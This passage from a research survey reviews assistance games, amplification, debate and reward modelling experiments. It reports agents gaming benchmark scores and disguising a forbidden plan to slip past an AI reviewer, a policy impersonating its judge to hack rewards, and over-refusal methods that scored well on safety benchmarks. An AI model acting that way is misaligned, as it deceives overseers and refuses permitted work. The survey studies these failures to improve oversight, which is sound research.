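Skalse and Abate (2024) proved, in *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification*, that very mild errors in a model of human behaviour can lead to very large errors in the inferred reward function, which is meant to represent what people want. They call a behavioural model robust to a particular kind of error if the inferred reward function always stays within a chosen distance of the true one. The distance is zero when both reward functions rank all possible policies in the same order. Comparing the reward values directly would be misleading, because multiplying every reward by a thousand changes the values but not the ranking.

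A simple case with the Boltzmann model suggests why. Suppose a person picks one option 98.9% of the time, a second 1% and a third 0.1%. The model implies that the second option is better than the third, because the person chose it ten times as often. If a few mistakes swap the two small percentages, the inferred ranking reverses, although the behaviour has changed by less than one percentage point. The robot would then choose wrongly between these two options if the first became unavailable. The definition of robustness is strict, though, because it has to hold for every reward function under consideration, so the result on a particular task could be better than the guarantee.

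One response is to improve the models of human behaviour. In *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Skalse and Abate (2024) describe work that accounts for people's impatience and attitudes to risk. They also describe an experiment by Chan and others in which more accurate models reduced the errors in the inferred reward. Shah and others tried to learn the behavioural model from data but ran into serious practical difficulties. Skalse and Abate don't expect anyone to remove all the errors, except perhaps in very narrow domains.

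Another response is to make the game work with whatever model of people turns out to be best. The reduction to a single-player problem produces a strategy for the robot that is optimal only if the human is perfectly rational. It also takes a lot of computation, because the coordinator has to consider every possible way of assigning the human an action for each goal. *An Efficient, Generalized Bellman Update For Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Malik, Palaniappan and colleagues, 2018) solves both problems by using the fact that the robot's response to each human action is already available during planning. The algorithm can therefore calculate how good each action is for a human with a given goal, and predict her choice from that.

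In one example, a human and a robot make either a sandwich or tomato soup, and at each step both can prepare bread, meat, tomatoes or nothing. The coordinator chooses among 4² rules for the human and 4 actions for the robot, which makes 64 combinations. With ten possible recipes, there would be more than four million. The new method considers only the robot's 4 actions in either case. It also works for imperfectly rational humans, including Boltzmann-rational ones, but someone must still specify how their choices depend on the calculated values.

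Richer interaction can reduce the ordinary kind of ambiguity. In *Interactive Inverse Reinforcement Learning for Cooperative Games* (Kleine Büning, George and Dimitrakakis, 2022), a human walks through a maze towards a target that the learner doesn't know, and the learner decides which doors to unlock. Each arrangement of doors makes the human choose a different path, so the learner can pick arrangements that reveal more about the target. Kleine Büning and colleagues prove that this works efficiently when the learner's choices affect the surroundings enough, but they assume that the human responds either optimally or according to the Boltzmann model. If a person is trying to reach one of two targets, their method can identify which one, but it can't distinguish that person from someone who is reliably trying to avoid that target.

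### People who teach and people who don't

The human in the paperclip example has a reason to teach, which raises the question of whether the robot should assume that she is teaching. Milli and Dragan (2019), in *Literal or Pedagogic Human?*, compare a literal human, who just does the task, with a pedagogic one, who chooses actions to inform a literal robot, meaning one that expects a literal human. A pedagogic robot expects a pedagogic human.

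They illustrate this with a robot that has to learn whether it may walk on the grass. When the grass is allowed, a literal human is equally likely to use the grass or the pavement, whereas a pedagogic human always uses the grass to show that it is allowed. Suppose the robot starts with even odds and sees someone take the pavement. A literal robot lowers the probability that grass is allowed to one third. A pedagogic robot lowers it to zero, which could easily be wrong if the person wasn't trying to teach.

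Milli and Dragan prove a ranking that holds in every game where the players share a reward. From best to worst, the pairs are:

1. pedagogic human and pedagogic robot
2. pedagogic human and literal robot
3. literal human and literal robot
4. literal human and pedagogic robot

The proof takes three steps. The pedagogic robot is by definition the best partner for a pedagogic human, so that pair does at least as well as a pedagogic human with a literal robot. A pedagogic human improves on a literal one when the robot is literal, so the second pair does at least as well as a literal human with a literal robot. The literal robot is the best partner for a literal human, so the third pair does at least as well as a literal human with a pedagogic robot. If designers don't know which kind of human the robot will work with, a wrong guess hurts performance less with a literal robot.

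Data from 60 people were even less favourable to the pedagogic robot. The participants moved through a grid of coloured tiles, where some colours lost them points, and half of them knew that another person would learn from their route. Even with the people who were trying to teach, the literal robot identified the losing colours slightly more often than the pedagogic robot did, although the difference wasn't statistically significant. Yet the pedagogic model had predicted people's behaviour fairly well. Milli and Dragan suggest that people vary in how much they teach, and they show that a robot can get worse at inferring what people want even as its model gets better at predicting what they do.

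Lazarski and Fernández Fisac (2026), in *Corrigible Assistance in One Round*, argue that the literal robot has a serious fault of its own. Their robot and human stack blocks into one of two shapes. At a certain point, someone who wants an L could equally well put the next block on top or at the side, while someone who wants the other shape has to put it at the side. If the robot gave the other shape a probability of b beforehand, a block at the side raises this to

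2b / (1 + b)

When b is less than a third, the result is still below one half, so the robot builds an L whatever the human does, and assuming she is more rational doesn't help. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues had noticed something similar in simulations, where teaching worked best if the robot expected a moderate amount of noise. A robot that expected perfect behaviour couldn't tell apart goals that led to the same best path.

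Lazarski and Fernández Fisac call a robot pragmatic if it expects the human to teach it. Such a robot infers that someone who wanted an L would have put the block on top to rule out the other shape, so it takes a block at the side as a clear request for the other shape. They prove that in games of this kind one round of such reasoning is enough to identify the goal, so the human can always get the shape she wants, however confident the robot was at first.

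Their example is also consistent with Milli and Dragan's ranking. Suppose the human wants an L 80% of the time and the robot knows this. The literal robot always builds an L, so it is wrong 20% of the time with either kind of human. The pragmatic robot is never wrong with a human who teaches, but it is wrong 40% of the time with one who doesn't, because half of the people who want an L happen to put their block at the side. Which robot is safer depends on whether people can learn how it interprets them, since a person who knows the pragmatic robot's convention can correct it, but nothing she could learn would help with the literal robot.

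### Several people, and many rounds

When the robot serves more than one person, the players no longer share a goal. *Multi-Principal Assistance Games* (Fickinger, Zhuang and colleagues, 2020) studies a robot that learns from several people and tries to maximise their combined welfare. Suppose the paperclip robot serves two people, the first with θ = 0.6 and the second with θ = 0.3. If both act honestly, the average θ is 0.45, the robot makes 50 of each item, and each person gets a reward of 50. If the second person pretends to care only about staples, the robot makes 90 staples, which gives the second person 63 and the first 36.

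Fickinger and colleagues apply a theorem by the philosopher Allan Gibbard, which implies that almost no way of combining people's preferences rules out gaining by pretending to have different ones. The exceptions allow only two possible outcomes or let one person decide everything. The theorem applies when people care much more about what the robot does later than about their own demonstrations. If pretending leaves them worse off during the demonstration, they have less reason to do it.

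Two recent papers extend the theory to repeated interaction. *Provably Optimal Learning Algorithms for Assistance Games* (Ananthakrishnan, Bedaywi and colleagues, 2026) studies a game in which the human's preferences can change every round, and the assistant sees her action and then the reward they both receive. With ten possible preferences and five actions for each player, there are more than 30 billion pairs of strategies, too many to try them all. The paper's algorithms run quickly and guarantee about 63% (1 − 1/e) of the reward of the best fixed pair, minus a shortfall that becomes negligible per round as the game goes on. No fast algorithm can guarantee a higher percentage unless a widely believed conjecture in complexity theory is false.

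However, the human has to run an algorithm too. She calculates good strategies for both players from the history of her preferences, and changes her own strategy only rarely, to give the assistant time to adapt. A program could do this easily, but it is hard to imagine a customer doing it.

In *The Oversight Game*, Overman and Bayati (2025) extend the off-switch game to many steps. At each step, the AI chooses whether to act or ask, and the human chooses whether to trust or oversee it. The human can change the action only if the AI asks and she is overseeing. Overman and Bayati prove that, under two conditions, if the AI gains by acting instead of asking, the change can't leave the human worse off. When either player changes strategy, that player's value must change by exactly as much as a single quantity shared by both players. Being asked must also not benefit the human in itself.

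Both conditions hold when the players have the same reward, but the guarantee is then nearly trivial, because whatever is good for one player is good for the other. Overman and Bayati's reward consists of a penalty for unsafe actions and small penalties for asking and overseeing. In one test, the penalty was 50 for an unsafe action and 0.1 each for asking and overseeing, so doing both at any single step was worthwhile if it had more than a 0.4% chance of preventing an unsafe action. This approach avoids inferring what people want only because somebody has already listed the unsafe actions.

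### A program as the principal

The game's definition requires a principal who knows θ and acts on it, and the theorems use nothing else about people. A stock-control program with θ = 0.52 could calculate the thresholds and make one paperclip and one staple, and the robot would respond to it as it would to a person.

A program would remove some of the difficulties. Developers can program both players to follow an agreed plan, which Hadfield-Menell and colleagues considered infeasible with people. They can also copy the program's decision rule into the robot, giving it an exact model of the program's behaviour. If the code specifies the reward and the planner separately, anyone who reads it can tell them apart, so Armstrong and Mindermann's problem doesn't arise. Carey's problem remains, because the error is in the robot.

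But developers who can read θ in one program can copy it into the other. The robot would then make 50 of each without a signal, the stock-control program would make two paperclips, and the total would be 51.04 instead of 51. Knowing θ can't reduce the best possible total, since the robot could always ignore it. Cooperative inverse reinforcement learning exists because people can't write their goals down, but here the goal is already written in a program, so the robot has nothing to infer.

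The substitution weakens the off-switch result less, because the robot can be uncertain about U even when it knows exactly what the goal is. It may not know whether an action will achieve that goal. Suppose a coding agent plans to install an update that it believes is 80% likely to work, with the same gains and losses as in the off-switch example. Waiting for a test suite to pass or block the update is worthwhile if the suite is wrong less than a third of the time. The agent defers because the tests provide information it lacks, and no model of a human is involved. As when it defers to a person, the agent defers less as it becomes more confident. If it were 99% sure that the update would work, it would wait only for tests that are wrong less than about 2% of the time.

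A neural network may behave as if it had a goal even though no line of its code states one. A robot assisting such a network would have to infer the goal from the network's behaviour. It would then face all the problems of behavioural models, with less reason to think that the network's mistakes resemble human ones.

Experimenters can also withhold a known goal from the robot, as they did when they trained the assistant AssistanceZero with simulated humans. The robot then has to infer the goal, and the experimenters can check whether it inferred correctly. But it learns to interpret the simulated human, so its usefulness to real people depends on how closely their behaviour matches the simulation.

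## Experiments in which a program takes the human's place

The first experiments with amplification and debate, in 2018, mostly used programs in place of people. A program can supply any amount of feedback cheaply, and if the task has a known answer, researchers can measure exactly how often the trained system is right. But these experiments test only the parts of a scheme that remain without the person, and those parts differ between studies.

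### Amplification with a hand-written expert

Christiano and colleagues tested amplification on five algorithmic tasks: applying a permutation many times, adding up a function over strings with blanks, working out a variable at the end of a chain of up to 64 definitions, finding which of several trees a point belongs to, and finding the shortest route between two points in a network. A hand-written program replaced H, the expert who splits questions and combines the answers. The program could also look up single facts, such as whether two points are linked, always correctly.

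The program did not have to contain much, as the shortest-route task shows. To find the first step from x to y, it gets a suggestion from the agent X. It then gets a second candidate, either from X again or by picking a random neighbour of x. If both candidates are neighbours of x, it gets X's estimate of how far each one is from y and returns the closer. X's early suggestions are useless, so the program mostly returns random neighbours. But it can detect a destination one step away without X's help. Once X has learned those cases, it can help with destinations two steps away, and so on. None of the five programs would have been efficient if run directly as a recursive procedure.

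In each training run, the experimenters called the program between 6,000 times (for the chain of definitions) and 24,000 times (for the shortest route). Ordinary supervised learning, with a correct answer for every question, used tens of millions of examples. Amplification needed so few calls because only the human predictor learned from them. X needed at worst modestly more training steps with amplification than with supervised learning, although each question took about twice as much computation. Both methods started on small problems and moved to larger ones as accuracy improved, so the gradual start doesn't explain the difference.

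The result is evidence that the training loop can work, because X learned all five tasks even though its targets depended on its own changing answers, which could easily have made training fail. But Christiano and colleagues state that the experiments don't show whether people can split interesting real-world tasks, or whether a model could learn the messy way in which people would split them. They expect realistic tasks to need far more data, since imitating H might then require a good language model.

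The Towers of Hanoi experiment by Meyerson and colleagues tests less of the scheme because it has no model that learns from the combined answers, as X does in amplification. It is still evidence that splitting and voting can work over a million steps.

### Debate with an image classifier as judge

In the 2018 debate experiment, Irving and colleagues showed two debaters a handwritten digit and hid it from the judge. The debaters' extra information was a substitute for greater intelligence. The judge was a neural network already trained to recognise digits from a few random bright pixels. One debater argued for the correct digit and the other for a wrong one. They took turns revealing one bright pixel each, up to a total of six or four, and the judge then decided.

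| Pixels revealed | Judge alone, random pixels | Debate, liar free to change its answer | Debate, liar committed in advance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 59.4% | 74.4% | 88.9% |
| 4 | 48.2% | 59.7% | 85.2% |

The last two columns differ only in precommitment. With precommitment, the liar must name its digit at the start. If it names an 8, every pixel it picks has to support an 8, and the honest debater can reply with pixels where an 8 would be dark. Without precommitment, the liar wins if the judge settles on any wrong digit, so it can start with pixels that suit an 8 and switch to a 3 once the honest debater has ruled out the 8. The rules forbid Alice from making the same move when she wants to switch from Alaska to Hawaii. With four pixels, debate raised the judge's accuracy by 11.5 percentage points without precommitment and by 37 with it.

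Comparing the judge in the committed version with a classifier working alone is fair, even though the judge chose between two digits and the classifier among ten. Irving and colleagues ran a separate game for each of the nine possible lies and counted the image as a win for the liar if any of them succeeded. The judge therefore had to favor the correct digit over all nine others, just as a classifier is right only when the correct digit outscores the other nine.

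Successful liars mostly claimed that the digit was an 8 or a 9. Passing off a 5 as an 8, or a 4 as a 9, was particularly easy. Irving and colleagues think the rules caused this, because an honest debater could reveal only bright pixels and so couldn't point to a dark spot where an 8 would have a stroke. If so, a more accurate judge might not have helped much, because the honest debater still couldn't have shown the decisive evidence.

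The experimenters also replaced the debaters with a search program that tried 10,000 continuations before each move and used the real judge to evaluate where they led. The result therefore shows that honesty has an advantage when both sides play very well, but not that training would produce such players. Unlike debaters who use words, who can lie about anything, these debaters couldn't lie about a pixel. Although no person had to judge a match, the judge still depended on people, because the network had learned what counts as a 5 from labelled handwriting.

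### Preferences generated from a score

In their 2017 experiments on reward modelling, Christiano, Leike and colleagues tested contractors against the program that judged clips by their hidden reward, using the same tasks for both. The contractors' comparisons were usually a little less useful than the same number from the program, as one would expect, since people make mistakes.

Human feedback sometimes worked better, though. With a simulated four-legged robot, this was apparently because the experimenters had asked people to favour clips in which it stood upright. In the racing game Enduro, contractors tended to reward any progress towards overtaking another car, before the game had awarded a point for it. In both cases people gave credit for promising attempts that the score ignored. A program that only reads off the score gives no such credit unless somebody writes in a rule for it,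 so replacing people can remove useful guidance as well as errors.

Ibarz, Leike and colleagues (2018) also generated preferences from Atari scores. Knowing the real score let them detect reward hacking they might otherwise have missed, such as the collapse in play when they froze the reward model. The reward model needs fresh comparisons throughout training, and a program has an advantage over people because it can keep supplying them.

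### A reward model in place of people

Measuring how such a collapse develops takes many more judgments than experimenters can afford to buy from people. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, obtained them from a "gold" reward model with six billion parameters, whose scores defined which answers were better. The gold model labelled 100,000 pairs of answers. The experimenters trained smaller reward models, with between 3 million and 3 billion parameters, on most of these labels. They then optimised answers against a smaller model and tracked how the gold model's scores changed.

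One way to optimise is best-of-n sampling, in which a language model writes n answers and the small reward model picks its favourite. The change in the gold score followed the formula

R = d × (α − β × d)

Here d measures how far the chosen answers have moved from what the language model would normally write. It is the square root of the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which is the average of the log-ratio that Stiennon and colleagues penalised in their summarisation work. For best-of-n, the KL divergence is log n − (n − 1)/n. The coefficient α sets how fast the answers improve at first, and β sets how fast the small model's errors reduce that gain. If α is 1 and β is 0.2, the gold score peaks at d = 2.5, with a gain of 1.25, which takes about 1,400 samples. At d = 5, the answers are no better than unoptimised ones. Gao and colleagues chose the formula from data on up to 1,000 samples,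 and it then predicted the results for up to 60,000.

Reinforcement learning produced a similar rise and fall, with log d in place of the second d in the formula. Larger reward models and more comparisons reduced the damage, but with fewer than about 2,000 comparisons the reward models did little better than chance. A penalty for drifting from the starting model had the same effect as stopping early. It didn't improve the gold score the policy reached at a given distance, although Gao and colleagues warn that this may depend on their training settings.

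The gold model's labels were correct by definition, so mistaken labels can't explain the fall. The small models went wrong on answers unlike the ones they had learned from. Algorithmic feedback, even if perfectly consistent, therefore doesn't prevent reward hacking when the policy is trained against a reward model learned from that feedback. A proof checker avoids the problem only if it checks the policy's proofs directly.

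The gold model is also not independent of people, because OpenAI had trained it on human comparisons for InstructGPT, an early model that follows instructions. If an answer would have fooled the contractors in a way the gold model learned to copy, the experiment counts it as good. Gao and colleagues acknowledge that their set-up omits this second kind of over-optimisation, which comes from the gap between people's labels and what people really want, and they cite the robot hand that only appeared to grasp. Their curves therefore measure how far the small reward models depart from the gold model, not how good the gold model was. Gao and colleagues add that reward models may resemble one another, in which case a small model could share some of the gold model's errors, which the experiment would also miss.

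Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, asked how much more optimisation extra comparisons can support. They prove that the gain in true reward is at most

σ × √(2 × min{K, log(1 + 2pM)})

where M is the number of comparisons, K is the permitted KL divergence, σ is the spread of true rewards and p is the share of all responses that would suit a given prompt. The reasoning behind the second term is fairly simple. M comparisons involve at most 2M responses, and about 2pM of these suit the prompt. The data contain no information about any others. The policy can do no better than pick the best of those 2pM, and the best of N draws from a normal distribution exceeds the average by at most σ√(2 log N).

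Because of the logarithm, the ceiling rises very slowly. If p is 1 and K isn't the limit, going from 600 comparisons to 300,000 raises it by only 37%. Aouad and colleagues tested this with a 70-billion-parameter gold model. For their smallest reward model, the predicted curve explained 99.2% of the variation in peak reward, against 57.1% for a straight line. A plain logarithm explained 99.0%, so the exact shape is less certain than the slow growth. Slow growth matters more when people paid by the hour label the clips than when a program does it for free, and it could decide whether the method is practical with human labelers.

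The slow growth persisted when Aouad and colleagues added random errors that changed about a third of the labels. These errors were independent, so they tended to average out, whereas systematic human errors would not. Aouad and colleagues leave tests with human preferences to future work.

All of these experiments test ordinary reward modelling, the component from which recursive reward modelling is built. None of them tests the recursion, which involves training one agent to help evaluate the next.

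### A simulated builder in Minecraft

When a program takes the human's place in cooperative inverse reinforcement learning, it has to simulate the person's behaviour, because the robot learns by watching what the person does. *AssistanceZero* (Laidlaw, Bronstein and colleagues, 2025) does this in a version of Minecraft, a game in which players build things out of blocks. The simulated human sees a blueprint of a house, but the assistant doesn't. A program compares the building with the blueprint, giving both players a point for each correct change and taking one away for each wrong one. There are more than 10⁴⁰⁰ possible blueprints, whereas earlier experiments had fewer than 20 possible goals.

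Standard reinforcement learning failed almost completely. Most of the blocks the assistant placed early in training were wrong, so it learned to place hardly any. To help, Laidlaw and colleagues tried rewarding it only for the blocks it placed itself. They point out that this could be dangerous, because the assistant may then gain by stopping the human from building so that it can place the blocks instead. Even with this and other help, it built only about 7% of the house. Their own method, AssistanceZero, learns to predict the blueprint and the human's next action separately, then plans ahead using both predictions. With the same simulated human, it built 27% of the house.

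Laidlaw and colleagues tried eight simulated humans. Some maximised the reward, others imitated recordings of five people, and a third group combined imitation with planning. The table lists one of each kind, with its error in predicting the actions of real people building alone.

| Builder | Prediction error (lower is better) | House completed after 10 minutes |
|---|---|---|
| Reward maximiser | 6.85 | 100% |
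| Imitation | 1.89 | 41% |
| Imitation with planning | 1.98 | 75% |
| Real people | – | 80% |

Another reward maximiser, which approximated the Boltzmann-rational human of the theory, predicted people even less well, with an error of 12.23. The assistants trained with the two reward maximisers were the worst of all, so the usual assumptions about rational behaviour were both inaccurate and harmful in this game. The simulated human that combined imitation with planning produced the best assistants, and with the assistant's help it needed 179 building actions instead of 245.

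Sixteen people then built houses with the assistant and needed significantly fewer actions than when building alone. They rated its helpfulness at 3.1 out of 5, compared with 4.0 for an expert human helper and 1.7 for an assistant that had learned by imitating such a helper. The way it responded to corrections impressed participants. When someone removed one or two misplaced blocks, it would remove the rest.

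This is good evidence that an assistant can learn from a simulated person and still be useful to real ones. But the participants were copying a blueprint from the experimenters, so each had a definite goal from the start. The study doesn't test what happens when people change their minds partway through, as someone designing their own house might.

The experiment also shows the limits of Kumar and Garrabrant's suggestion for this scheme. Although the goal and the reward were purely algorithmic, the assistant still had to learn a detailed model of human behaviour, because its job was to work with people. The more the simulated human behaved like a person, the better the assistant tended to be. Laidlaw and colleagues propose a similar game for coding assistants, in which the hidden goal is a set of tests. If the user couldn't see some of the tests, the assistant would have a reason to fix bugs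 the user hadn't noticed. It would gain less from fooling the user but would still have to understand the user's requests.

### Benchmark scores as feedback for alignment research

In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) used scores, rather than a person's judgment, to assess whether alignment research by teams of AI agents had succeeded. Each team tried to reduce one of ten faults in a small language model, such as deception, sycophancy or a readiness to obey disguised harmful requests. The agents read the literature, proposed a training method, ran it for about half an hour and received a score. They repeated this process for up to 48 hours.

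For each benchmark, the score is the share of the possible improvement that the method achieved:

(new score − original score) / (perfect score − original score)

The agents tried to raise the geometric mean of these shares over three to five benchmarks, so they had to improve on every one. A method that closes 80% of the gap on two benchmarks and none of it on a third has a geometric mean of zero, but an ordinary average of 53%.

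Only some of this feedback is algorithmic. Programs check general ability in three ways, by comparing multiple-choice answers, matching the final number in a mathematics problem, and testing whether a reply follows instructions that code can verify. Some of the safety benchmarks match text or compare probabilities by rule, while others use a language model to grade free-form answers. A further audit relies entirely on AI feedback, since Claude Sonnet 4.6 both invents the test conversations and grades them. The blog version, *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner), says that "an objective benchmark, not a fallible human" decides whether a fix works. That description fits the programs but is too generous to the AI graders, which can also be wrong, and the paper's own wording is more cautious.

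The best methods reduced all ten faults, and the improvement carried over to benchmarks the agents had never seen. On the seven faults for which human researchers proposed methods, the agents' best method beat the best human one. The comparison favored the agents, because the 28 researchers had up to eight hours for each idea and couldn't revise it after seeing a score, while the agents' result was the best of about 150 attempts. In an earlier experiment with automated researchers, Anthropic used a stronger human baseline, for which two of its own researchers spent seven days refining existing methods.

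Chen and colleagues also tested what happens when a team is scored on only one benchmark. On a benchmark for prompt injection (hidden instructions in the material a model is processing), the team's best method closed 70.9% of the gap. On two related benchmarks it closed 2.0% and −11.9%, the negative figure meaning that the model got worse. Teams that worked on a single benchmark for harmful requests did no better on the others. Some of their highest-scoring methods had simply taught the model to refuse, and a separate check for excessive refusal caught these methods. In the worst case, the model complied with only 6% of harmless requests. This is ordinary reward hacking, with a researcher in the role of the policy, and it happened because the benchmark measured only refusals of harmful requests.

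Even the full set of checks missed some damage. For all ten faults, the winning method reduced the model's ability to follow instructions, and for five of them the drop was 9.5 to 12 percentage points. The instruction-following check passed these methods because its sample of 200 prompts was too small to confirm a drop of that size. Chen and colleagues say that passing the check rules out a collapse but doesn't show that the model's abilities are unchanged.

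The agents also sometimes tried to exploit the scoring. Monitors found cheating in 39 of 1,601 attempts. In 26 of these, an agent resubmitted the same method in the hope that random variation would give it a higher score. In others, agents built training data that copied a benchmark's format, or disguised a forbidden plan to get it past the AI reviewer. Only the resubmissions gained anything, and none of the cheating attempts became a reported method.

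People still supplied the goal by choosing the ten faults and checking samples from every benchmark by hand. Bowkis and colleagues worry most about research that is hard to supervise, where a result that looks compelling can contain an error that neither people nor agents notice. Chen and colleagues chose measurable faults partly to avoid that danger, and they accept that their findings may not extend to such research. A fault that nobody has discovered has no benchmark, so the agents would have no score to improve.

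## Experiments in which an AI model takes the human's place

When no benchmark or checking program exists, developers can have another AI model grade the work. Anthropic's *Constitutional AI* (2022) had a model judge answers against a list of written principles, and in 2023 Lee and colleagues proposed AI feedback as a way to scale up reinforcement learning from human feedback. In the most direct version, a language model grades each answer, and that grade is used as the reward.

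An AI judge works automatically, but its standards still come from human text and ratings. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) cites work by Zheng and others in which strong AI judges agreed with human preferences more than 80% of the time. The same judges also favoured answers because of their position, length or resemblance to the judge's own writing. A model can learn to prefer longer answers from human raters, but the preference for its own writing is an error the model introduces.

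Experimenters sometimes use AI judges as a cheap substitute for people when testing schemes meant for human judges. But developers may also use AI judges in actual training. In the Google DeepMind blog post *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, Brown-Cohen and Kenton expect current AI systems to supply the reward for training the next generation, partly because a single attempt at a long task can run to millions of tokens. People would then write the rules of the debate and audit the results, but they wouldn't judge individual answers. Experiments with AI judges are direct evidence about this kind of training, but they apply to debates with human judges only by analogy.

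### Weak judges and strong debaters

In *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs*, Kenton, Siegel and colleagues (2024) explicitly used AI models as stand-ins for human judges. They turned nine sets of questions into choices between two answers and had Gemini 1.5 Pro argue before judges that were mostly weaker models. In debate, two copies of Gemini argued for opposite answers. In consultancy, the baseline, the judge could question a single copy, which argued for the wrong answer half the time. Judges were more accurate with debate than with consultancy on every type of task.

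Consultancy is easy to beat, though, when half the consultants are arguing for something false. A harder test compares debate with letting the judge answer the question unaided. When the debaters could read an article that the judge couldn't see, debate helped every judge but the weakest, although the judges did better if they read the article themselves. When the judge had the same information as the debaters, as in mathematics and logic, debate gave a small advantage or none. This second case is more important, since people overseeing a very capable AI will often have all the documents but be unable to follow the reasoning.

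The results looked better for debate when the AI could choose its own side. On text questions with no hidden article, it chose the right answer 84% of the time, so a judge who always agreed with it would be right just as often but would reward every mistake. Consultancy pushed judges toward always agreeing, because consultants were about as convincing when they had chosen the wrong answer as when they had chosen the right one. In debate, judges caught many more of the mistakes but also rejected more of the right answers.

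It is unclear how much of this applies to people. The experiment can show that a judge with a particular handicap, such as not having read the article, can still use a debate, but not that people have the same handicaps as a small language model. Asking the AI judges to reason before deciding either made them less accurate or made no difference, which one wouldn't expect of a human jury. Kenton and colleagues also suspect that their judges had been trained far more on answering questions than on weighing arguments. They say a key uncertainty is whether people could follow a superhuman AI's arguments at all, and no experiment with weak models could settle that.

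### When a critic helps

The mixed results did not settle when an AI judge benefits from hearing an opposing argument. Elasky and colleagues tested this with a more cooperative game. A proposer writes a solution, a critic says whether it agrees and why, and a weaker judge decides whether the solution is right. The critic can agree if it finds nothing wrong. In the consultancy baseline, the proposer defends its solution with no critic.

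They score the judge with a measure called macro-F1. For solutions that are really right, precision is the share of the judge's acceptances that are correct, and recall is the share of right solutions that the judge accepts. The F1 score combines them:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

Macro-F1 is the average of a judge's F1 scores for correct and wrong solutions, so it penalises judges that accept every solution. For example, with Claude Opus 4.6 as the consultant, Opus 4.5 as the judge accepted every solution. It was right 60.8% of the time, but its macro-F1 was only 0.378 because its F1 score for wrong solutions was zero.

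The table shows how much debate improved macro-F1 over consultancy, and how often the judge checked the solution for itself when its verdict was correct.

| Debater and judge | Task | Gain from debate (points) | Judge checks, consultancy | Judge checks, debate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-122B and 35B | Code | 14.0 | 99% | 98% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro and 3 Flash | Visual puzzles | 14.0 | 88% | 91% |
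| Opus 4.6 and 4.5 | Visual puzzles | 15.7 | 100% | 100% |
| gpt-oss-120B and 20B | Code | 1.4, not significant | 82% | 31% |
| Qwen3.5-35B and Qwen3-4B | Code | −0.2, not significant | 67% | 53% |

The first gain depends partly on the wording of the judge's prompt, and a simpler prompt reduced it to 7.3 points. In the three successful pairings, the critic was better at telling right solutions from wrong ones than the judge was alone, and the judge treated the critic's claims as something to check. In the other two, the critic was no better than the judge, and the judge tended to summarise the critique without checking it. Since both conditions failed together, these five pairings can't show which one matters more, and Elasky and colleagues present the rule as a hypothesis. The debater was better at checking solutions than at writing them in all five pairings, so this more obvious explanation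 can't account for why debate helped in only three.

Most of the benefit came from judges rejecting more wrong solutions. In the successful pairings, they accepted wrong solutions 7 to 10 percentage points less often and rejected correct ones about as often as before. Rejecting more wrong solutions is more valuable for training than accepting more correct ones, because a policy rewarded for a wrong solution learns to produce more like it. Further rounds of rebuttal after a single critique changed almost nothing.

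Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026) also tested debate on mathematics problems in *When does debate help a weak judge?*, a blog post that they rewrote in June. The gpt-oss pair, which had gained nothing from debate on code, scored 0.682 with consultancy and 0.746 with debate. But the same judge scored 0.750 when it saw only the solution, with nobody arguing for it, so debate had only undone the damage from the consultant's advocacy.

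Elasky and colleagues also question how much checking the judges do. The larger Qwen judge had a recall of 0.875 on problems where the critic was right and 0.466 on problems where the critic was wrong. Harder problems probably explain some of the difference, but they conclude that the judges are likely "just rubber stamping". If so, the scheme works only as well as the critic. That was safe enough here because nobody had trained these critics to win.

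Another cooperative method depends on honest advisers in the same way. In Jiang, Chen and colleagues (2026), *Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight*, two AI advisers start with different answers, look for exactly where they disagree, and may change their answers. On expert-level questions, weaker judges were 62.1% accurate with this method and 49.2% accurate with standard debate.

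Cooperative advisers can help even a judge who can only guess. Standard debate always ends in disagreement, so this judge is right half the time. Suppose the cooperative advisers agree on the right answer in 50% of cases, agree on the wrong one in 20%, and stay divided in 30%. A judge who accepts any agreement and otherwise guesses is right 65% of the time. But the judge contributes almost nothing to this result, and if both advisers wanted to mislead the judge, they could agree on a falsehood. Jiang and colleagues assume that the advisers broadly follow instructions and reason reliably, but debate was meant for AI systems about which nobody can assume this.

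### Training against a judge

Irving and colleagues proposed debate as a way to train AI. *Training Language Models to Win Debates With Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* (2024) reported that training models to win debates made the judge more accurate. But the debaters had to defend assigned answers, so the study couldn't test whether this training improves the answers a model chooses for itself.

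In 2026 the research group Arcadia Alignment looked for a cheaper way to study this. For each of 28 questions, a model wrote 50 solutions and 50 critiques of every solution, and the group selected those that did best with a weaker judge. On programming problems, selecting solutions more strictly raised the judge's approval but lowered accuracy. Showing the judge a critique reduced this problem. Also selecting the most damaging critiques didn't detectably help further, although a small gain would have been hard to see with so few questions.

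Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026), in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, ran the full training. Their policy was a model of the Gemini 2.5 Flash class, and the judge was the smaller Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, which they kept frozen. The tasks were competition-style mathematics problems with known answers, which they used to measure accuracy but not to train the debaters. The judge could solve about 67% of the validation problems held back from training. The policy started slightly below the judge's accuracy and soon overtook it.

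One round of the game goes as follows:

1. Alice writes a solution and a final answer.
2. Bob, who is the same model with a different prompt, writes a critique.
3. The judge reads both and decides eight times whether Alice's final answer is right.
4. Alice's reward is the share of decisions in her favour, and Bob gets the rest. If six of the eight favour Alice, she gets 0.75 and he gets 0.25.

The baseline has no Bob, and the judge reads only Alice's solution. A third version uses a verifiable reward, which a program gives when Alice's answer matches the correct one. After training, developers would keep only Alice's first turn, so Bob's only purpose is to improve the reward.

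The baseline policy soon began judge hacking, which is reward hacking that exploits a judge's errors. Its reward kept rising while its accuracy peaked and then fell. Alice began inserting commentary that impersonated the judge or Bob. This commentary appeared in about 90% of her solutions by 30% of the way through training, and in nearly all of them by 60%. The judge's written assessments shrank from 3,000 words to 500 and became more superficial.

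With debate, accuracy peaked at 74.7% on validation problems and then stayed level. The baseline peaked at 72.6% and the verifiable reward at 77.3%, so debate recovered

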